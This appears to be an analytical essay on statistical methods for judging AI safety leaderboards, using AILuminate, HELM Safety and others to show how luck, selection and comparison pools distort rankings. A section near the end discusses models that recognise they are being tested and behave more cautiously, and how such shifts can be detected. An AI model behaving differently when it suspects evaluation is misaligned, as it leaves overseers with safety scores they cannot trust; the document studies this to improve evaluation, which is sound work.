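An analyst who knew how many variants each developer tried, and how those variants scored, could build a rank-matched benchmark. For each developer, the analyst would draw that many scores from a pool of comparable variants and keep the best, then sort the best scores across developers and repeat the process. The pool must include the scores of unsuccessful variants. Published scores have already been selected, so keeping the best of 27 draws from them would count the selection twice.

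The leaderboard's operators would need item-level results for every variant to determine whether a lead is due to chance in the choice of items. Resampling the items for all variants at once would reproduce the correlations between their scores, so the operators wouldn't have to assume how large those correlations are.

Yang and Chen also ask for a record showing that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any results. Their guarantee fails if the developer uses each score to design the next variant, which is a normal way to develop a model. A declared count of variants doesn't reveal whether this happened. Without this record, the developer can retest the chosen model on new items it didn't use to choose the model. This removes the advantage the model gained from luck on the original items, but the number of attempts still matters for judging the developer's method.

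*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every private score permanently and limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Arena has not adopted this. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares the results with them privately. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release, but the policy does not specify how many are enough or whether the earlier votes are then removed. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the number of variants.

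On October 8, 2026, Arena also launched an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents on failures such as unauthorized actions and deceptive completion in real users' sessions. If developers can try unreleased variants in those sessions, this safety ranking will need the same disclosures.

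## Choosing comparable models for a safety leaderboard, with AILuminate as the example

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks with the AI industry, runs a family of chatbot safety tests called AILuminate. AILuminate already grades each submission against a reference score from other models, though not in the way a rank-matched benchmark would.

### How AILuminate sets its grades

AILuminate's main test sends each chatbot 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime, self-harm, hate and breaches of privacy. Each prompt is one message with no follow-up. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines a submission as the complete chatbot, including its settings and any filters on its answers. Changing any part makes it a different submission.

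*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines a submission's score as the percentage of its responses that violate a written standard, so lower is better. Several specialised language models judge each response, and people check a small share of the judgements. MLCommons keeps secret how it combines the models' judgements so that nobody can use the rule to get a perfect score.

The grade mostly depends on the ratio of this percentage to the reference. MLCommons still uses the thresholds from the 2025 paper:

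| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference rate |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons sets the reference at the second-lowest violation rate among systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the reference is an order statistic.

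MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 submissions to the first English version. Four were graded Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor, and none was Excellent. One of the Very Good submissions was Gemma 2 9B, which is small enough to count toward the reference. Since its violation rate was less than half the reference rate, the reference must have come from another small model.

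AILuminate grades every submission against this one reference, regardless of the submission's rank or the number of submissions. Suppose that one comparable submission in ten has less than half the reference's violation rate and so earns a Very Good grade. A board of 15 would then have at least one Very Good submission 79% of the time, and a board of 100 would have about ten. A fixed reference suits a buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot meets a standard, but it doesn't show whether the leader did better than the best of 15 or 100 random submissions. A rank-matched benchmark tests this by setting a different threshold for each rank and adjusting it for the number of submissions.

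A submission can also pass a fixed threshold by luck. An Excellent grade allows about 12 violations in 12,000 responses. A submission with a true violation rate of 0.15% has about a 9% chance of staying within that limit. Among 20 such submissions with independent results, there is about an 85% chance that at least one will.

Most of the 24 AI benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues reviewed don't report the statistical significance of their results. Ghosh and colleagues do estimate how much error comes from one source, the models that judge the answers, and warn that the resulting range can span several grades. MLCommons designed these judges to miss as few violations as possible, so they flag many harmless answers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters much less for the grades because the reference has the same bias.

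Comparing a submission with a reference only partly corrects for the judges' errors. Suppose the judges wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers and miss no violations. A submission with a true violation rate of 0.5% would score about 1.5%, and a reference with a true rate of 2% would score about 3%. The submission has a quarter of the reference's violations but appears to have half. A submission with no violations at all would score 1%, ten times the limit for Excellent. These errors affect a rank-matched benchmark less, because the same judges would score the random submissions, and false alarms that affect every submission equally don't change the ranking.

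### Three things a random draw could replace

There seems to be no published rank-matched benchmark for an AI safety leaderboard, so what follows is a proposal. Anyone who builds one has to decide what the random draw replaces.

| The draw replaces | It preserves | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The result on each item | The difficulty of each item | Some submissions are safer than others |
| The whole submission | All of a submission's results together | The leader is safer than the best of equally many comparable submissions |
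| A developer's set of submissions | The number of submissions per developer | One developer's submissions are safer than other developers' |

Replacing the result on each item would mean shuffling the results on each prompt among the submissions, much as the earnings study reshuffled errors among analysts. This chance model, in which no submission has a consistent advantage, is easy to reject. Suppose that 14 submissions each violate the standard on 1% of prompts and a fifteenth violates it on 31%, for an average of 3%. After shuffling, every submission scores close to 3%, with a standard deviation of at most 0.16 percentage points. The real leader, at about 1%, is roughly 13 standard deviations better than chance, although it is no safer than 13 of its 14 rivals.

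Real models differ consistently. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found significant differences in safety scores between models and between subject areas. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimate that a 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark, though each pair had eight chances to differ. Since almost everyone would accept that some models are safer than others, rejecting the item-level chance model adds little.

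Researchers can still use item-level results to measure luck in the choice of prompts, as Xu and colleagues did for coding tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page has the responses of 81 models to 400 harmful requests. MLCommons doesn't release item-level results for its official test, even to the chatbot's developer.

Replacing whole submissions is a suitable way to test a claim about first place. The analyst draws as many submissions as there are on the board, keeps each one's results intact, and sorts them. The pool should exclude the leader. If the analyst drew 15 submissions with replacement from AILuminate's own 15, the draw would include the leader about 64% of the time, so the leader's tail probability could never be lower than that.

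Testing a claim about a developer requires a different random draw. On AILuminate's English list, both of Anthropic's submissions were graded Very Good. If an analyst shuffled the list's 15 grades at random, Anthropic would get two of the four Very Good grades 5.7% of the time. But Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta also had two submissions each, and at least one of the five developers would get two Very Good grades in about 28% of shuffles. Anthropic's result is therefore weak evidence that its models are safer than other developers', unless someone had chosen to test Anthropic before seeing the grades.

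A developer's models tend to resemble one another. For most developers, MLCommons chose one leading model and one cheaper or more accessible one. Four of the six developers with both kinds got the same grade for the two models.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of resemblance in *AI Cartography*, using the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tests capability. Across more than 4,000 models, the contributor accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, the model's architecture for 4%, and how the contributor had tuned the model for use for 2%. Some of the 9% could reflect better methods among some contributors. Many entries were also fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so they are not independent samples.

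### How close the match should be

The comparable pool should contain submissions that had similar advantages to the leader, apart from the one that the claim is about.

Suppose that older models pass 70% of a safety test on average and this year's models pass 80%, with a standard deviation of 3 points in each group. Twenty of this year's models enter a leaderboard, and the leader passes 86%. Its tail probability is the chance that the best of 20 models drawn at random from a comparison pool would score at least as high. If the pool contains nine older models for every new one, that probability is about 4%, which makes the leader look exceptional. But this loose match counts the progress shared by all of this year's models as evidence for the leader. In a pool of this year's models alone, the probability is 37%, and the best of 20 would score 85.6% on average.

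The comparison pool can also match the leader too closely. Suppose a developer invents a form of safety training that raises the pass rate by 9 points, and its model leads the board with 89%. Among this year's other models, which lack this training, the best of 20 random draws would score that high only about 3% of the time. But if the analyst restricts the pool to models with the same training, the average model in the pool also scores 89%. The best of 20 draws would then almost always beat the leader, even though the training works well. A comparison with that pool can only test whether the leader is unusually safe for a model with this training.

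An analyst who wants to test a safety method should match models on traits the method didn't affect. Release date and the computing power used to train the base model are good candidates. Epoch AI publishes both, though training compute is not always known. It also publishes a capability index and lists whether each model's weights are open.

Matching models on their final capability is riskier because safety training can change it. In Hardy and colleagues' regression, chat training was associated with lower general ability. If a safety method also made a model less capable, matching on final capability would compare it with weaker models than it would have matched before the safety training.

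#### Release date, size and base model

AILuminate considers only small models for its reference but grades chatbots of every size against it. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, so the same chatbot could get a lower grade on a later version of the test. A fair comparison would use models released within a few months of one another and grades or scores from the same version of the test.

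For fine-tuned models, the choice of base model may matter more than the date. Someone claiming that their fine-tuning makes a model safer should compare their model with other fine-tuned versions of the same base. Otherwise, a developer who started from a safe base model would get credit for the work of whoever trained it.

Each extra matching variable leaves fewer comparable models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a current safety leaderboard, reports results for 54 models on its test of chemical misuse. Splitting them by three release periods, three sizes, and open or closed weights would leave an average of three per group. An analyst might do better to predict each model's score from these variables and compare how far the models' actual scores exceed the predictions.

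#### Open weights, filters and test conditions

Open-weight models often do worse on safety tests. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they fared worst on a new tracker of how AI agents behave. But a difference between open and closed models can come from filters as well as the models themselves.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This simulates what a determined attacker could do, since anyone with the weights can leave out the classifiers. The index fairly compares how much harm each release makes possible, but is less fair as a comparison of safety training, because classifiers may be helping the closed models.

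Filters can make a large difference to a model's grade. On AILuminate's English list, Mistral Large and the much smaller Ministral 8B were rated Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their answers. A developer claiming a safer product can count the filter as part of the advantage. But if the claim is about the underlying model, the pool should contain only submissions with the same kind of filter, or only submissions without one. MLCommons separates "bare models" from complete systems in its later French results, which makes both comparisons easier.

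Tests with the same name may not be comparable either. The HarmBench results from the Stanford AIMS Lab come from another Stanford leaderboard, which sends each harmful request directly. The original HarmBench disguises the requests with 16 attack methods and uses a different model to judge the answers. Pooling the two sets of results would compare models tested on direct requests with models tested on disguised ones.

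On Gray Swan's tracker, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both models have closed weights, and their reports on the tracker are dated one day apart, so they match well on access and date. The figures alone don't show whether the difference comes from the models or from filters.

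#### Missing submissions

The public list may be a poor pool of comparable models if developers can choose whether to appear on it. MLCommons' French results give grades for three submissions and list three others, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met the requirements but have no grades because their developers either prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. If the missing submissions are mostly unsafe, a pool drawn from the list is too safe and the leader will look less impressive than it should, whereas if they are mostly safe, it will look more impressive than it should.

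MLCommons also lets developers run a private practice test with the official judges and about half of the full prompt set. They can use the results internally but can't publish them under MLCommons' name. A developer could test many versions this way and enter only the best, as on Chatbot Arena.

### How far safety scores track capability

Whether to match models on capability depends on how closely safety scores follow capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, such as exam questions and mathematics problems. It combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted average that varied most between models. This score captured about 71% of the variation across the tests. The paper then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their capability ranking.

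Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. MT-Bench, which measures how well a model's answers fit human preferences, had a correlation of 0.787 with capability and 0.798 with training compute. For Chatbot Arena, the figures were 0.621 and 0.615. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so MT-Bench tracked general capability about as well as a typical capability test would. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a developer presents a capability gain as progress on safety.

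If the relationship is roughly linear, matching models exactly on capability would reduce the standard deviation of their scores by about 38% at a correlation of 0.787, but by only about 8% at 0.4, which Ren and colleagues use as the upper limit for "low". Matching on capability is therefore essential for some safety tests but makes almost no difference for others.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena reward helpful answers, so they poorly predict results on a test like AILuminate, where a refusal is usually enough to pass. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results suggest that refusal tests measure something different. They estimated each model's ability on eight safety benchmarks and looked for a few underlying traits to explain the results. A single trait explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data badly. Three traits explained 77%. These were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is,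 and how it handles harm that depends on context.

Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another refusal test, with a correlation of 0.89. But scores on both tests had correlations of about −0.7 with scores on a test that rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. If capability mainly determined all three scores, the correlations should all be positive. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). The study didn't measure capability directly, so more capable models may still be more truthful or refuse more.

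*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) likewise treats safety benchmarks as measures of different kinds of harm rather than of one shared competence. AILuminate's English grades also show little sign that larger models are safer. Llama 3.1 got the same grade with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion, and Google's small Gemma 2 got a better grade than its much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. A five-grade scale is too coarse to reveal small differences, though.

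For refusal tests, the tendency to refuse harmless requests may matter more than capability. MLCommons acknowledges that a chatbot could do well on AILuminate without giving any useful answers, though it believes such chatbots are rare. The top scorer on a refusal test could simply be the strictest submission. To support a claim that a model is safer without being less useful, an analyst could compare it with submissions that refuse about as many harmless requests. The Artificial Analysis index instead uses a weighted average of harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals.

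### The top 1% after noise control

Adjustments like these can change the top of a leaderboard much more than the rest. Hardy and colleagues estimated the general ability behind each model's results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, controlling for size, contributor and type of tuning, and then ranked the models again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the old one, and about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% stayed in that group, whereas 64% of the models in the bottom 1% stayed in theirs.

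Under a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.86 would keep about half of the top 1% in the top 1%. The very top was therefore much less stable than expected from the overall correlation. Hardy and colleagues conclude that top positions are very sensitive to noise from sources such as contributors' practices.

Some of what the adjustment removed may have been real skill. The new ranking measures general ability, so a model that led because it was exceptionally good at one of the six tests would drop. Controlling for the contributor could also remove part of the advantage a developer gains from better methods, just as matching on safety training does. The result comes from a capability leaderboard, and nobody seems to have tried to reproduce it on a safety leaderboard. The result is still a good reason to report how the leader's tail probability changes between several reasonable pools.

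### Models that recognise the test

A safety score can beat every suitable benchmark and still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That doesn't show that the model behaved better as a result.

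Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how large the effect could be by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every item, the typical model's safety score rose enough to turn a 50% chance of passing an item into about 84%. If all models improved equally during testing, their ranks would stay the same. But a model that recognised tests more often than others, and became more cautious when it did, would rise in the ranking, and comparing it with random submissions on the same test wouldn't show why.

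Unusual patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, exposed only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout. Also comparing each model's results with its earlier ones raised this to at least 94%. These models were only following an instruction, and a model that had learned to hide the change could be much harder to catch.

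## A rank-matched benchmark for a safety leaderboard, step by step

Stanford University's HELM Safety leaderboard has enough public data to try a rank-matched benchmark. The closest published work, by Xu and colleagues, covers 14 benchmarks, none of which tests safety. The procedure below is therefore a proposal, and its results are new calculations from published scores.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) averages five tests into one score between 0 and 1, where higher is safer. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and Anthropic Red Team send requests a model should not comply with. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and BBQ tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions.

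Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores for 39 models. Five share first place at 0.98: OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Some of these ties probably come from rounding to two decimals.

Most of the spread comes from HarmBench, so whether a model ranks as the safest on HELM depends largely on its HarmBench score. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), GPT-5's average is about 0.14 higher than xAI's Grok 4's. The difference between their HarmBench scores, 0.98 and 0.40, accounts for four-fifths of that gap.

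Anyone can run the whole procedure on this board because item-level results for 81 models are public. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes them for HarmBench's 400 items, and four companion pages cover BBQ (999 items), Anthropic Red Team (995), XSTest (450) and SimpleSafetyTests (100).

### The procedure

The tested entries can be a whole leaderboard or one developer's models. Together they make up the real board, which the analyst compares with random boards of the same size.

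1. Before seeing any scores, fix the claim, the tested entries, the ranks to examine and the rules for the comparable pool.

2. Remove the tested entries from the pool, along with near-copies of them.

3. Sort the tested entries and the pool into matched groups, such as models released in the same year.

4. Draw a random board. From each group, take as many pool entries as there are tested entries in that group, and keep each entry's item results together.

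5. Draw one set of items with replacement and rescore every entry on it. On HELM, draw separately within each of the five tests, so that each test keeps its size and its one-fifth weight.

6. Sort the random board and store the score at each chosen rank.

7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until there are B random boards, for example 9,999.

8. At each rank, count the random boards that reach the real board's score, and compute (1 + count)/(B + 1).

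The added 1 in the last step counts the real board. If the same process had produced the real board and the random ones, the real board would be equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 boards. If none of 999 random boards is as good as the real one, the added 1 makes the estimated probability one in a thousand, the smallest value that 999 boards can support, instead of zero. With 9,999 boards, the standard error of a 5% tail probability is about 0.2 percentage points.

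Step 5 can count the same luck twice. The pool's published scores already contain luck in the items, and redrawing the items adds more. For the hundred equal models described earlier, this would raise the expected top score from 84.5% to 86.3%, so a good leader could look ordinary. The remedy is to pull each pool score towards its group's average before adding the effect of the redraw. The distance from the average shrinks by a factor of

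√(1 − v/s²)

where s² is the variance of the published scores and v is the part of it that comes from luck in the items. The variance after the redraw is then s² again.

This hardly matters on HELM. With the item counts above, the standard error is about 0.0025 for GPT-5 and at most 0.008 for Grok 4, while the scores of other developers' 2025 models have a standard deviation of 0.04. The example below therefore skips step 5 and uses exact probabilities instead of simulation.

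### Why a board can't be its own pool

If an analyst skips step 2 and draws N entries with replacement from the same board of N, the leader's tail probability has a high floor, as in the AILuminate example. The probability that none of the N draws is the leader is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to 37% on a long board, so the floor is about 63% even if the leader passes every item and its rivals fail half of them.

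Lower ranks have the same problem. On a long board, at least 54% of random boards match or beat the real tenth-best score. On HELM's board of 39 models, the five-way tie means that 99.5% of random boards would match the top score.

Removing only the leader causes the opposite error. If there are no ties, the leader outscores everything left in the pool, so no random board can match it and the count is always zero. The analyst can then make the tail probability as small as they like by running more boards, so even the leader of the hundred equal models would always pass the test.

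The analyst can avoid both errors by naming the tested entries in advance and taking the pool from the rest of the board. But if the claim is about whichever model comes first, the analyst is testing the whole board and has to take the pool from somewhere else.

Self-comparison does less harm when the pool is large. Knicker and colleagues left each investor's own deals in the pool, but a random draw from a group of 20 deals would return the investor's real deal only 5% of the time.

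### A test that needs no tail model

When a pool has few high scores, step 8 depends heavily on them, and fitting a curve to them has the problems explained earlier. The analyst can avoid both issues by merging the tested entries with the pool and looking only at the order.

Suppose there are 10 tested models and 60 in the pool. If the tested models have no advantage, all 70 are exchangeable, meaning that any reordering of them is equally likely. The best of the 70 is then a tested model with probability 10/70, or about 14%. All of the top three are tested models with probability

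(10/70) × (9/69) × (8/68) ≈ 0.2%

This holds for any distribution of scores, including one with an infinite mean.

The general rule also handles ties. Let n be the number of tested models, M the number in the pool, and T the number in the merged list that score at least as high as the k-th best tested model. The tail probability at rank k is the chance that at least k of those T models are tested ones:

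the sum, over j from k to the smaller of n and T, of C(n, j) · C(M, T − j) / C(n + M, T)

The test doesn't account for the size of a lead, so a model that has half the runner-up's failure rate gets the same result as one that barely wins. It also needs a large enough pool, because a single tested model that comes first has a tail probability of 1/(M + 1), which reaches 5% only with at least 19 other models.

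### OpenAI's six models from 2025

HELM's average score rose from about 0.87 for models released in 2024 to 0.93 for those released in 2025, so a fair comparison should use models released in the same year. Six of the 21 models from 2025 are OpenAI's. The table tests the claim that these six are safer than the other 15. The "random draws" column is based on drawing six models at a time from those 15, with replacement. The "merged list" column uses the formula above.

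| Rank among OpenAI's models | Score | Other developers' models scoring at least as high | Tail probability, random draws | Tail probability, merged list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 34% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1 | 5.6% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 2 | 3.5% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 2 | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 2 | 0.02% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 2 | 0.0006% | 0.05% |

Even the weakest of OpenAI's six models ranks in the top eight of 21. If the ranking were random, this would happen only about once in 2,000 times, so it is evidence of an advantage. OpenAI's share of first place is not evidence of one, because three models tie at 0.98, and a random ranking would put at least one OpenAI model among them 66% of the time.

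The random draws give much smaller probabilities because they are made as if the 15 other models were the entire population. Those models are a small sample, and another 15 might have included more high scores. The merged list accounts for luck in both groups. At rank six the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 90, and running more random boards would not reduce the difference.

Even the 0.05% figure makes the result look more surprising than it is. Nobody specified this claim before the scores came out, and OpenAI is an obvious choice for anyone who has already seen them. The six models also share data, methods and staff, so they are not six independent draws. Any developer with one good training recipe could place several models near the top.

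Drawing whole developers at random, instead of individual models, accounts for the recipe that a developer's models share. The 21 models come from 13 developers. OpenAI has the second-highest average score (0.97), behind Moonshot, which has only one model. A developer named in advance would finish in the top two by luck 2/13 of the time, or about 15%. OpenAI's models clearly did well, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI is better than other developers at making models that do well on HELM.

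The grading could also have favoured OpenAI's models. In the first version of HELM Safety, Kaiyom and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as one of two judges. If it was lenient towards answers from related models, that leniency would appear as an advantage for OpenAI in both tests. Regrading the same answers with judges from other developers would be a simple way to check for this.

### Several ranks at once

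The more ranks an analyst examines, the more likely it is that at least one will look unusual by luck. A joint band sets a threshold at every rank so that a leaderboard with no real advantage has a 5% chance of crossing any threshold.

To build the band, the analyst treats each random board as if it were the real one, computes its tail probability at every chosen rank, and keeps the smallest for each board. The cut-off is the value that only 5% of these smallest probabilities are at or below. At each rank, the band extends up to the highest score whose tail probability is above the cut-off.

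There are only 54,264 ways to choose which six of the 21 models are tested, so the cut-off for OpenAI's six models can be calculated exactly. The cut-off is a tail probability of 2.9%. In 4.9% of the choices, at least one of the six ranks has a tail probability that low or lower, and the next possible cut-off would raise this share above 5%. OpenAI's fifth and sixth models therefore fall outside the joint band, but its fourth, at 3.1%, is inside it.

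A Bonferroni correction for six ranks would lower the threshold to 0.8%, which only the sixth model meets. The correction is stricter than necessary because results at neighbouring ranks tend to be correlated.

### Equal models on smaller tests

Luck in which prompts are chosen matters much more on leaderboards where the top models fail very few of them. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* ranks eight older models by how many seriously harmful responses they gave to 1,000 prompts. The five best models gave 8, 10, 13, 14 and 16 such responses.

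Suppose these five models are equally safe, each with a true failure rate of 1.22%, their average, and that their errors are independent. We would then expect them to have about 8.2, 10.5, 12.2, 13.9 and 16.2 failures, from best to worst, which almost exactly matches the real counts. The order of the top five therefore gives no reason to think any of them is safer than the others. Luck can't explain the whole board, since GPT-4o came last with 67 failures.

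This comparison takes the average from the same five models, so it can test only the spread between them. Choosing the top five after seeing the results also makes them look more alike. If the same prompts were hard for all five, luck would produce a smaller spread than estimated here, and some of the observed spread could reflect true differences.

An analyst also needs to know how many responses each score is based on. In June 2026, GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench*, a leaderboard for AI use in Singapore, listed refusal rates for 58 models, with an average of 88% and a top score of 96%. It uses 50 prompts across four scenarios, which could mean 50 or 200 responses per model.

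If there were 50 responses, the best of 58 equal models with independent errors would reach 96% on about nine boards in ten. With 200 responses, it would reach 96% on fewer than one board in a hundred. Some of the scores are odd-numbered percentages such as 95%, which 50 equally weighted pass-or-fail results can't produce, so 200 is more likely. The top two entries have identical results on all three of the board's measures. They may be the same model listed twice, and step 2 should remove such near-copies.

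### Ties at zero failures

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, according to Future of Life Institute. A perfect score on a short test leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. A model with a true failure rate of f passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a perfect score can't rule out at 95% confidence:

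f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This limit is about 3% for 100 prompts and 0.3% for 1,000. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 requests in ten wordings each, and a model handles all ten wordings of a request alike, the limit is about 3% again.

Those limits apply to a model chosen in advance. If 20 models each have a true failure rate of 0.3%, each has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 prompts, and there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. A limit that holds for all 20 at once uses 5%/20, or 0.25%, in place of 5%, which raises the limit to about 0.6%.

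In step 8, a random board that ties with the real one counts as reaching its score. This makes the test slightly conservative, but it prevents an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order, from deciding first place. Splitting ties equally, as Xu and colleagues did, is better for estimating how often each model would lead.

When the top score is perfect, a random board can at most match it, so the number of perfect scores can be more informative than first place. If the same 20 models all had a 0.3% failure rate, four or more would get perfect scores only 1.6% of the time. Four perfect scores would therefore be good evidence that some of the models fail less often than 0.3%, but finding the safest of the four would take more prompts or harder ones.

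### Planting an improved model

An analyst can measure the procedure's power by giving a model a known advantage, as Harvey and Liu did with mutual funds. The analyst first picks pool entries at random to stand in for the tested ones, so that they have no advantage on average. The analyst then changes a fixed share of one entry's failed items to passes and runs the whole procedure. After many repetitions, the share of significant results is the power to detect an improvement of that size. When no items are changed, the procedure should give false alarms at the intended rate.

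For the hundred equal models, which fail 20% of 500 items, the top score is significant at the 5% level from about 86%. Planting one better model gives these results:

| True pass rate of the planted model | Failures removed | Boards with a significant top score |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 20% | 19% |
| 86% | 30% | 60% |
| 88% | 40% | 95% |

The threshold rises when true pass rates vary more across the pool. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it is about 91%, and a planted model's failures would have to fall by more than half for it to have an even chance of crossing the threshold.

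The merged-list test can have no power at all. With 10 tested models and 60 others, first place has a tail probability of 14% however good the leader is, so if only one of the ten has improved, a test based on first place can never detect it at the 5% level. Testing that model alone against the 60 others would give a tail probability of 1/61, or 1.6%, if it came first. An analyst who expects one model to stand out should therefore test only that model.

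A new model has almost no room to stand out from HELM's 2025 group. Suppose a developer tests one against the 21 models already listed. If it ranks first alone, its tail probability is 1/22, or 4.5%. If it ties with the three models at 0.98, the probability is 4/22, or 18%. To rank first alone, it would need a score of at least 0.99 on this scale, which means about half as many failures as the current leaders.

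### New prompts and new models

Once the analyst has picked a leader, testing it on new prompts avoids the winner's curse, so ordinary error bars are valid.

A new test may have too few prompts to confirm a small difference between models. Suppose the two best models on Scale AI's board have true failure rates of 0.8% and 1.0%. With independent errors, a new test would need about 28,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the 5% level. Confirming a difference between 0.8% and 1.6% would take about 2,300.

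Changing the kind of prompt is a tougher check. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench twice, once with plain requests and once with text that an automated attack called GCG added to each request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first both times, scoring 0.98 and 0.88. Six of the other eight models changed rank. For example, GPT-4 Turbo fell from third to sixth, and the smaller version of Llama 3 rose from sixth to third.

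Models rank in the same general order on HELM Safety and on AIR-Bench, a second Stanford test, which covers risks named in regulations and company policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists eight models, from GPT-5 at 0.93 to Grok 4 at 0.40, in the same order as on HELM Safety, where two of them tie. If the two tests had nothing in common, the chance of such a match would be about one in 20,000, so luck in the choice of prompts can't explain the broad ranking. However, AIR-Bench has been public since 2024, so developers could have trained on its prompts. A match on a test with secret prompts would be more convincing.

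A claim about a developer or a training method can be tested on new models, just as a claim about a single model can be tested on new prompts. We can use HELM's 2024 group to choose a developer and its 2025 group to test the choice. OpenAI had the highest average of the ten developers in the 2024 group, at about 0.95, and came second of 13 in the 2025 group. The tail probability is still 15%, but the choice no longer depends on the 2025 scores.
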